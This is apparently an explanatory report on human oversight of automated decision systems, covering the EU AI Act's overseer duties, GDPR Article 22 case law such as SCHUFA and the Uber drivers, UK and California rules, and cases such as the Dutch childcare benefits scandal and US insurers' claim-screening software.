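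The council would therefore have to put its arrangements in writing before the first claim. If it promised that a caseworker would examine every rejection in full, the authority could later compare that promise with her caseload. An ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants has no such duty, nor does a hospital whose sepsis software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### Can the overseer see the inputs in a single case?

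Article 14 entitles the overseer to understand the system, but does not expressly entitle them to see the data behind one person's score. Sterz and colleagues noticed that the article's list of the overseer's abilities does not mention inputs. The neighbouring articles only partly make up for this omission.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, and the oversight measures. Where applicable or appropriate, the instructions also cover how well the system works for particular groups, what input data it needs, and any features that help to explain its output. From these the caseworker could learn that the software uses income, rent and household size, but not that it had used last year's income for the claimant, who has since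 lost her job.

Logs could show that, but the Act does not clearly require them to. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that a high-risk system must be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must cover the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. It therefore sets no minimum contents for the housing benefit software's log.

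A log can also omit what the overseer did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or how people exercised oversight. For example, a log might show that the caseworker accepted a score at 10.42, but not whether she had opened the file.

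There is a good argument that the Act gives the overseer access to the inputs by implication. She must be able to interpret an output correctly and to override it "in any particular situation". She cannot sensibly do either without knowing what the score was based on, and she can hardly oversee the system effectively if she has to guess. But the legislators expressly required biometric logs to include input data and could have done the same here. They also seem to have accepted that some systems will have few interpretation tools, since Article 14 refers to the tools "available".

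The argument for giving overseers access to the inputs is stronger when their main job is to judge individual cases, as the caseworker's is, than when they monitor thousands of decisions for unusual patterns. Until a court or a technical standard settles the question, a deployer that wants its staff to see the inputs should make that a condition of the purchase.

Claimants have a more explicit right to an explanation than caseworkers do. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right excludes critical infrastructure systems and applies only where other EU law does not already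 provide it. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only as products, so it would not help the sepsis patient's family.

The council, not the caseworker, must give this explanation, and the main elements of a decision may not include every input. But a council that cannot tell its own caseworker what a score was based on will struggle to explain the decision to the claimant. Article 86 therefore gives the council a practical reason to demand that information from its supplier.

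### Who can be fined

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the current Article 99 on penalties. The article applies to "operators", meaning providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and providers' authorised representatives. The list does not include an employee who oversees a system for her employer.

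A deployer that breaches Article 26, for instance by assigning untrained overseers, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to a provider whose system does not meet Article 14. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000. Authorities setting a fine must consider, among other things, the harm, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and what technical and organisational measures the operator had taken.

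Articles 27 and 86 are missing from the list of breaches that carry these fines. Member states must still provide penalties for any infringement by an operator, but they choose the penalties. They also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. The council might be fined in one country for failing to train its caseworkers but receive only a warning or an order to improve in another.

A deployer can be an individual who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. For example, a self-employed recruiter who screens applicants with AI and checks its output is both deployer and overseer. She could be fined in her own name, but as the deployer rather than the overseer.

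### Does the Act require a named, personally liable overseer?

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to human beings, so the council has to know who they are. "The benefits team" would be a poor answer if an inspector asked which people had the training and authority. The article does not require one publicly named person to be held responsible if the system goes wrong, and the Act does not require the council to publish the overseers' names, give them to claimants or enter them in a register of overseers. The deployer must tell people affected by an Annex III system that it is using the system, but need not say who oversees it. Even the biometric logs that identify the two checkers are for the deployer and the authorities, not the public.

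McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the human in the loop is, or how to enforce the requirement. She is right that nobody specifies who it is. She describes companies that dismissed senior staff and then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. The Act allows this because an overseer need not be an employee. Her point about enforcement is less convincing, because a deployer can be fined for breaking Article 26.

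Other rules are more specific about who does what. EU device law requires manufacturers to register their compliance person by name and protects that person from disadvantage for doing the job properly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires providers to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must describe this allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code applies to companies that build the largest models, not to a council that uses benefits software.

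The overseer's protection is also limited. EU whistleblowing law protects people who report infringements of the Act, so the council could not lawfully punish the caseworker for reporting that it had ignored a dangerous fault. But overriding a score is not reporting an infringement. If her manager marks her down for rejecting too many scores, the Act gives her no specific remedy, although the manager's action might show that she never had the authority Article 26 requires.

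National law can add to the Act's requirements. Member states may adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better, and may encourage collective agreements that do so. A union could negotiate a maximum caseload for overseers, or a ban on using override rates in appraisals. In public administration, Italy's 2025 AI law, Law 132, lets officials use AI only as support and makes the person who decides solely responsible for the measures and proceedings in which they used it. An older Italian law requires public bodies to give the parties to a proceeding the name of the official in charge. A claimant in Italy could therefore learn that official's name, which the AI Act does not require anyone to disclose, although the official may not be the person who checked the score.

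An overseer can also face personal consequences under professional and employment law. A doctor who ignores obvious signs of sepsis because no alert appeared may have to answer to her licensing body, and an employer may discipline a caseworker who approves claims unread. Compensation for the person harmed depends on negligence and product liability law. These consequences would exist without Article 14, because they follow from the overseer's profession, contract or conduct. The Act may still affect them indirectly, because a court or tribunal judging an overseer's conduct could ask whether her employer had given her the training and authority the Act requires.

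### When the duties begin

The amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including the housing benefit software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk as products, such as the sepsis software, the duties were postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, though the proposed revision of device law could change their legal position before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to problems with technical standards.

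Many older systems will be exempt for longer. The Act's rules apply to a system already on the market or in service before its date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank with credit scoring software from early 2027 could keep using it for years without having to appoint a trained overseer under Article 26. The exemption also gives the bank's supplier a reason to avoid redesigning the software, even if a new design would help staff catch errors. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so the council and its supplier must comply by then even if the system's design hasn't changed.

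It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, takes effect. The postponement covers the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, which are in a different chapter from Article 86. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Claimants who want an explanation before December 2027 may do better to rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

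The extra time helps providers only if they learn what effective oversight requires in practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the Act, and a provider that follows the final versions will be presumed to comply with it. In May 2026, Data Protection Report counted three available as drafts for public comment. These covered risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, not human oversight, and most of the others were still in preparation. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission planned further guidelines to help organisations comply. Providers designing systems for December 2027 may have to choose their screens, logs and override controls before they know how an authority will judge them.

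## When is a human signature too little for a decision to count as human?

The GDPR gives people rights against decisions that a machine makes alone. Those rights mostly disappear once a person has taken a real part, so an organisation has an incentive to add a human signature. If a council's software rejected housing benefit claims by itself, the council would need a law that allowed it to automate the decision, and claimants could demand an explanation of the software's logic. Neither rule would apply if a caseworker genuinely decided each claim with the software's help.

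Rules that apply only to "solely" automated decisions can tempt organisations to claim more human involvement than there was. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this practice to greenwashing and argues that such rules leave people knowing very little about systems that involve a human. That is slightly overstated, because people can ask for a copy of their personal data whoever made the decision, though they may lose the right to learn how the system used it.

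### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based only on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

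The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to health data and other sensitive information.

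The legal effect of human involvement therefore depends on when it happens. A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person takes a real part before it is made, while human review of an automated decision on request is a safeguard within Article 22. A bank that lets software refuse loans and offers a human review afterwards may be acting lawfully, but it can't use the later review to argue that a human made the original decision.

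Article 22 does not define how much human involvement is enough. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines that European data protection authorities have issued to fill this gap. Under these guidelines, the involvement must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

### SCHUFA and the bank that saw only a score

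A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend.

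The lender could not have told her either. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) records that a lender that buys such a score generally does not have the information behind it. An employee who signed the lender's refusal would have known that the score was low but not why. The company that produced the score had the explanation but denied making a decision.

The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to disclose more, and OQ took the matter to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the Court of Justice. On 7 December 2023 the judges worked through three conditions:

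1. **There must be a decision.** The judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases.

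The score was therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges also worried that if the score were only a preparatory step, an agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to the lender, and applicants would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

On this reasoning, the lender's signature comes too late if the score has already settled the outcome. If a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score, having a clerk sign each refusal does not help SCHUFA. SCHUFA would have a much better case if the bank refused only 500 of them because its staff often found savings or a steady job that outweighed the score. The judges set no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that they relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, so an agency could dispute the facts in another case.

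Under the ruling, the same credit score could be a decision when one bank uses it and mere information when another does, which is awkward for the credit agency because it controls neither bank. But the agency can ask its customers how they use its scores and limit that use in its contracts. A loan applicant can do neither, which is a good reason to put the burden on the agency.

SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The obvious candidate was a German law on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this law was enough because it regulated the use of scores, not their creation.

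### Dun & Bradstreet and what a company must explain

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data.

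The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell an applicant how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. Giving her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law may not automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake.

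These rights belong to the applicant, not to the employee who reviews the decision, but they make it harder to justify withholding information from that employee. A company that can tell an applicant which changes would have altered her result can give its reviewer the same information before the decision goes out.

### Uber's risk team in Cracow

In 2021, four Uber drivers were in court in Amsterdam over messages saying the company had closed their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them, and they wanted to know how.

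Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company described a two-stage process. Software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then decided whether to close the account, and internal protocols required them to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information.

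The district court had accepted this account in March 2021. In a companion case (discussed in van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), it ordered the rival company Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. This was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated, because Uber had not shown that its staff's review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court looked for proof that the process had worked as described. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the three decisions, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Cracow team had spoken to a blocked driver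 before deciding whether to close the account.

Uber lost because it could not show that the two employees had used their authority or followed their instructions to look beyond the software. They had both on paper, and the judges did not find that they lacked the power to keep a driver on the platform. Uber's failure to show this doesn't prove that the employees did nothing, since a company may have records that it fails to produce in court, but only the company could have kept them.

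The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the judges found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. That is a fairly low bar, because an interviewer can listen and then follow the software anyway. Because the decision was not solely automated, he also had no right to an explanation of its logic. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The AI Act has since narrowed this gap, because its right to an explanation does not require a decision to be solely automated.

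The other three drivers were entitled to know which factors led to the decisions and how much weight each carried, in enough detail to understand the reasons. The judges accepted that Uber might keep some details secret, but not that trade secrecy justified withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the district court imposed €584,000 in penalties for its failure to explain the dismissals of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

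### An €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority later found that many other cases had no human review. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for closing accounts without human involvement, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case began with a complaint to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It covered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent removals for low customer ratings.

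Uber plans to appeal. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company denies ever having automated permanent removals and calls the fine disproportionate. Uber says low ratings led to the removal of 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. If the fine is upheld, it will show how expensive it can be to have no human reviewer, but not how thorough a reviewer has to be, because the authority found that Uber had none.

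A foundation acting for drivers is challenging decisions that no person could realistically sign one by one. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software chooses which driver to offer a trip and sets the pay for it. Even if a court agrees that these decisions are automated, it will still have to decide whether they affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

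EU law on platform work is stricter about dismissals. Under a 2024 directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override those systems, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

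### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

Article 22 still applies in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to judge whether a person had really taken part. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, October 2026) still described Article 22 as the EU's restriction on automated decisions.

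The UK has gone further. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that they do not apply to earlier decisions. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Data Protection Act applies the same wording to the police in its section *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Anyone applying the general test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers may make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

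The regulator describes the Act's reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). Organisations may now automate most significant decisions that do not use sensitive data, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A company therefore has less reason to pretend that a human reviewed a decision than it had under the prohibition. It still has some, because an employer that rejects 10,000 applicants by software would need staff to handle the challenges.

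The regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as draft guidance in March and kept the older version available until the new one was finished. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton (2026), under the draft reviewers should understand the system's output and have real authority to override it. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* adds that involvement must be active rather than token. The reviewer must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

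The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations are implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO also found many employers using recruitment software were probably making solely automated decisions. Some of those employers may have believed that a recruiter's presence was enough human involvement.

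Older advice from the regulator gives more practical guidance on detecting a token reviewer. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes a proposal that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions might count as solely automated. Reviewers should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

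A careful reviewer will usually agree with a good system, so a high rate of agreement is not suspicious in itself. But suppose 5% of a system's 1,000 fraud flags are wrong and careful review would catch half of those errors. The reviewer should then reverse about 25 flags. If she reverses none, either the system is much more accurate than expected or she is not really reviewing the flags.

### California's definition

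California has written its test into regulations under its consumer privacy law. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, whether or not the technology uses AI. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The text that Syrenis, a seller of privacy software, reproduces requires three things of a human reviewer:

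- She must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision.
- She must review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- She must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a letting company's software rates a prospective tenant "high risk", the decision on the application counts as human only if the agent knows what the rating means, looks at relevant evidence such as payslips and references, and can accept the tenant anyway. It doesn't count as human if she has that power but only ever looks at the rating, or if she studies the whole file but needs her manager's permission to disagree.

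The second requirement is stricter than the US rule for exempt clinical software because California requires the reviewer to actually review the basis for the advice, whereas the US rule depends on whether a doctor could. But California's definition does not expressly entitle the reviewer to see the data behind the rating, and it sets no minimum time for each case.

National Law Review expects the work to fall to relatively senior employees, because they have the authority to change decisions. Senior employees probably also have less time for each file. A company could instead give junior staff that authority, which would satisfy the third requirement without moving the work to senior employees.

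Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes the definition as a carve-out. A business that meets it is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, including the duties to notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. The business itself judges whether it meets the definition, and a tenant who never receives a notice has little reason to question that judgement. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

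### The tests compared

| Test | Authority | Information | Actual review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as applied to Uber | Power to change the decision, under European guidelines | Competence to judge the case; Uber's own protocols called for facts beyond the software's | Evidence that staff influenced the outcome | In force |
| GDPR Article 22, as applied to SCHUFA | Formal authority at the lender was not enough | Lenders generally lacked the factors and weights | The lender must not draw strongly on the score | In force |
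| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Real power to override, under draft guidance | Understanding of the output, under draft guidance | "Meaningful" involvement, which the draft reads as active | In force since February |
| California | Authority to make or change the decision | Knowledge of how to interpret the output, and other relevant information | Analysis of both | In force, with duties for existing users from January 2027 |

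None of these tests makes the reviewer personally liable. European and UK law place the duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and California places them on the business. The GDPR also requires the controller to be able to show that it complies with data protection principles. The Amsterdam judges therefore expected evidence from Uber and made their orders against the company, not the two employees in Cracow.

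## What happened where overseers could not see what the system relied on?

Uber lost its court case in Amsterdam because it could not show that its employees had looked beyond the software. Staff at the Dutch tax office did check by hand the benefit applications that a risk model had flagged. But nobody told them why the model had flagged an application, so they could not see that it treated foreign nationality as a warning sign.

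### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch government covers part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final entitlement later, so a family that loses its entitlement must repay money it has already spent.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax office's benefits department ran a "risk classification model" every month before it paid out childcare and housing benefits. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) described the model to parliament. Staff chose a set of indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. The model learned from thousands of applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect, and gave more weight to the indicators that best separated the two groups. Each new application received a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05,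 and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The department sent the highest-scoring applications to reviewers, and the number it sent depended on how many the reviewers could handle.

The department later expanded the model's training data with cases that the model itself had selected. The ministry admits that staff wrongly cut benefits when families' documents went missing or were not recorded properly. If the model then learned from those cases as examples of "incorrect" applications, it would have given similar families higher scores. The department also added randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

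The model made no decisions about entitlement, and the reviewers had the formal power to disagree with it. They checked each application against the law and could ask for documents before they approved, raised, lowered or stopped the benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that reviewers could label an applicant a fraudster no matter how small the error.

The reviewers saw the application and the family's file, but not the score or the reason for the selection. They could not defer to a score they didn't know, but they also didn't know which detail had raised the suspicion, so they could not have explained the selection to parents. According to Amnesty, parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. In 2021 the department tried out a successor that showed reviewers why it had selected a case, so that they could tell the applicant.

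### The role of nationality

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The department had included it partly because of a benefit fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more errors in foreign applicants' forms. The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, so it did not single out people with dual nationality, although later accounts often suggest that it did. The department removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019.

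Staff also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the department investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

A reviewer could hardly have discovered the nationality indicator from individual files. Officials saw the pattern only when they looked at the thousand highest childcare benefit scores together. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented. This was partly because low-income families receive the largest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias. It also conceded that until late 2019 the department had not thought enough about the model's output as a whole.

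### How many people, and how much harm?

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits department, reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, including about 26,000 applications for childcare benefit. Reviewers lowered or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest, so they were not simply confirming the model's suspicions. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2023) counts almost 6,000 increases.

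The ministry and Amnesty differ on what happened while families waited. Amnesty says the immediate effect of selection was that benefits were suspended. The ministry says new applicants waited for their first payment, sometimes for months, while existing claimants kept their old benefit and waited only for the increase they had requested. It accepts that the delay could push a new applicant into financial difficulty.

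The department's response to errors caused the worst harm. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own share, could cost a family its whole benefit. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If the debt exceeded €3,000, the department could assume intent or gross negligence without checking, and then refuse to let the parent pay in instalments. Amnesty describes families who lost their homes and marriages that broke up.

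The model did not cause all of this. It selected only about 5,500 of the recognised victims of the scandal, which affected tens of thousands of parents. The 2024 study compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons, and found no sign that reviewers had treated the model's cases more harshly. When a family had not fully answered a request for information, the law required the department to send a reminder before stopping a benefit. Among such childcare cases, the department sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group.

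This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show the treatment was fair. Department staff examined the files, although two outside professors checked the method and results. The staff compared the model's cases with others the department also considered risky, and did not judge whether any decision was right. The comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

### Who bore the consequences?

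Families bore the consequences first. In November 2021, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million. Its decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), penalises three unlawful practices: keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the childcare model, and using it to search for organised fraud. The authority also found the last two discriminatory. The minister had already admitted the violations, although in 2021 the government still argued to Amnesty that asking about Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected that argument, because a question about Dutch citizenship separates people by nationality.

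In April 2022 the authority imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Like the previous fine, it was paid with public money. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the blacklist included 270,000 people. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* says the information about them was wrong in many cases.

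The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented. The political consequence was brief for the prime minister, Mark Rutte. His party won the election two months later, and he led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office.

Compensation has taken much longer. The government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. By March 2026, about 19,000 had also applied for additional damages, and about 3,300 of them had received a settlement or decision, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2026). The number of victims is uncertain. When no copy of a letter existed, officials had accepted parents' word that it never arrived, but in 2024 they learned of a record of letters sent and replies received. The ministry says only a full reassessment of each case could show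 how much difference the record would have made, and it is not reopening past awards.

### Was the model or the law to blame?

*Blind voor mens en recht*, the February 2024 report of a second inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, gave a much wider explanation, blaming the cabinet, parliament and the courts. Lawmakers had made citizens responsible for getting complicated rules right and had blurred the difference between a mistake and fraud. The government counted on reclaimed benefits to justify the cost of enforcement, which rewarded officials for finding fraud where there was none. Administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and still failed to protect people.

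The 2024 comparison supports much of this. If families selected in other ways received the same treatment, showing reviewers the score would not have saved a parent with a missing signature. Reviewers could reject the model's flag, but they worked under a strict reading of the law that turned small errors into ruinous debts.

Even given the wider explanation, the model mattered because it affected whose errors the department found, although the law determined how much those errors cost. If two parents made the same mistake, the one without Dutch nationality was more likely to have her application checked. The inquiry counted the risk profiles among the violations of fundamental rights. It also warned that the scandal "could happen again tomorrow" because the patterns behind it remained.

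In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an advisory body set up partly in response to the scandal, called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's work on profiling, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that nobody has convincingly shown that the profiling works. The commission says the government should prove that the method is effective and does not discriminate before using it again. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the commission also found that citizens often do not know they are being profiled or by what criteria.

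The commission's alternatives include random checks, which Ghebreab says research has found to be at least as effective as profiling. That can't be true of every model, since one that can predict errors will find more of them per check than random selection. But an agency needs a random sample to learn whether its model can do this. The Dutch model's correction rate of 60% to 70% is hard to interpret without the rate among randomly chosen applications, and some of those corrections were themselves unjust. The benefits department argues that it cannot check every application by hand and still needs some way to choose which ones to check. The government may decline the commission's advice. In June the commission concluded in its final report that promised reforms against discrimination remained unfulfilled, according to NL Times' *State Commission* (2026).

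### Cigna's PxDx

Reviewers at Cigna, a large US health insurer, could have obtained the information they were missing. Company doctors had the formal power to approve or refuse payment for tests and treatments. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described their use of a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checked whether the procedure on a claim was on Cigna's list of acceptable procedures for the diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a doctor to refuse.

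According to ProPublica, the doctors saw batches of claims and signed them off without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50. Internal records reportedly showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. The account does not suggest that Cigna had barred the doctors from those files, but they had no sign of why a particular patient might need a test that the list did not allow.

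Patients bore the immediate cost of refused claims. One man received a bill of about $350 for a vitamin D test that an outside reviewer later found he had needed. The sums were often small, so many patients probably paid rather than appealed, and their refused claims never came to anyone's attention.

Cigna disputes the account. It describes PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI, that checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures and helps doctors get paid faster. It also says the check does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient can still owe money for a test they have already had, and may avoid the next one for that reason.

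Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let some claims continue. The patients' plan documents promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and the patients argue that signing a batch of the software's results broke that promise. At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the judge made no finding about how Cigna's doctors had worked.

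### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The allegations against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, are mainly about pressure. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the federal government pays for. naviHealth's care coordinators followed each patient's progress, and company doctors had the formal power to end coverage.

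These employees had the prediction and could consult the patient's medical notes, but they could see less of the method behind the prediction. A lawsuit alleges that patients and their doctors could not get the program's report because the company treated it as proprietary.

STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to a caseload's average, a coordinator could give one patient ten extra days only by taking ten days from others. Employees who missed the target reportedly risked discipline or dismissal. A coordinator who knew the prediction was wrong for a patient could therefore still have a strong reason to follow it.

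UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes the program as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The number of patients affected is unknown. The lawsuit alleges an error rate of 90%, based on the share of refusals overturned on appeal. But only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the lawsuit, and they probably have unusually strong cases, so the figure cannot be the error rate for everyone. Firmer evidence of a change comes from a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures do not show how much of the rise was due to the program.

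Families say they paid for care themselves after coverage ended. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg, allegedly spent more than $12,000 a month for about a year. His estate is one of the plaintiffs. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two to proceed. Both concern the insurance contract, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

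### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several US states have responded by regulating who may refuse a claim.

| State | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely only on data about groups |
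| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, either wholly or partly |
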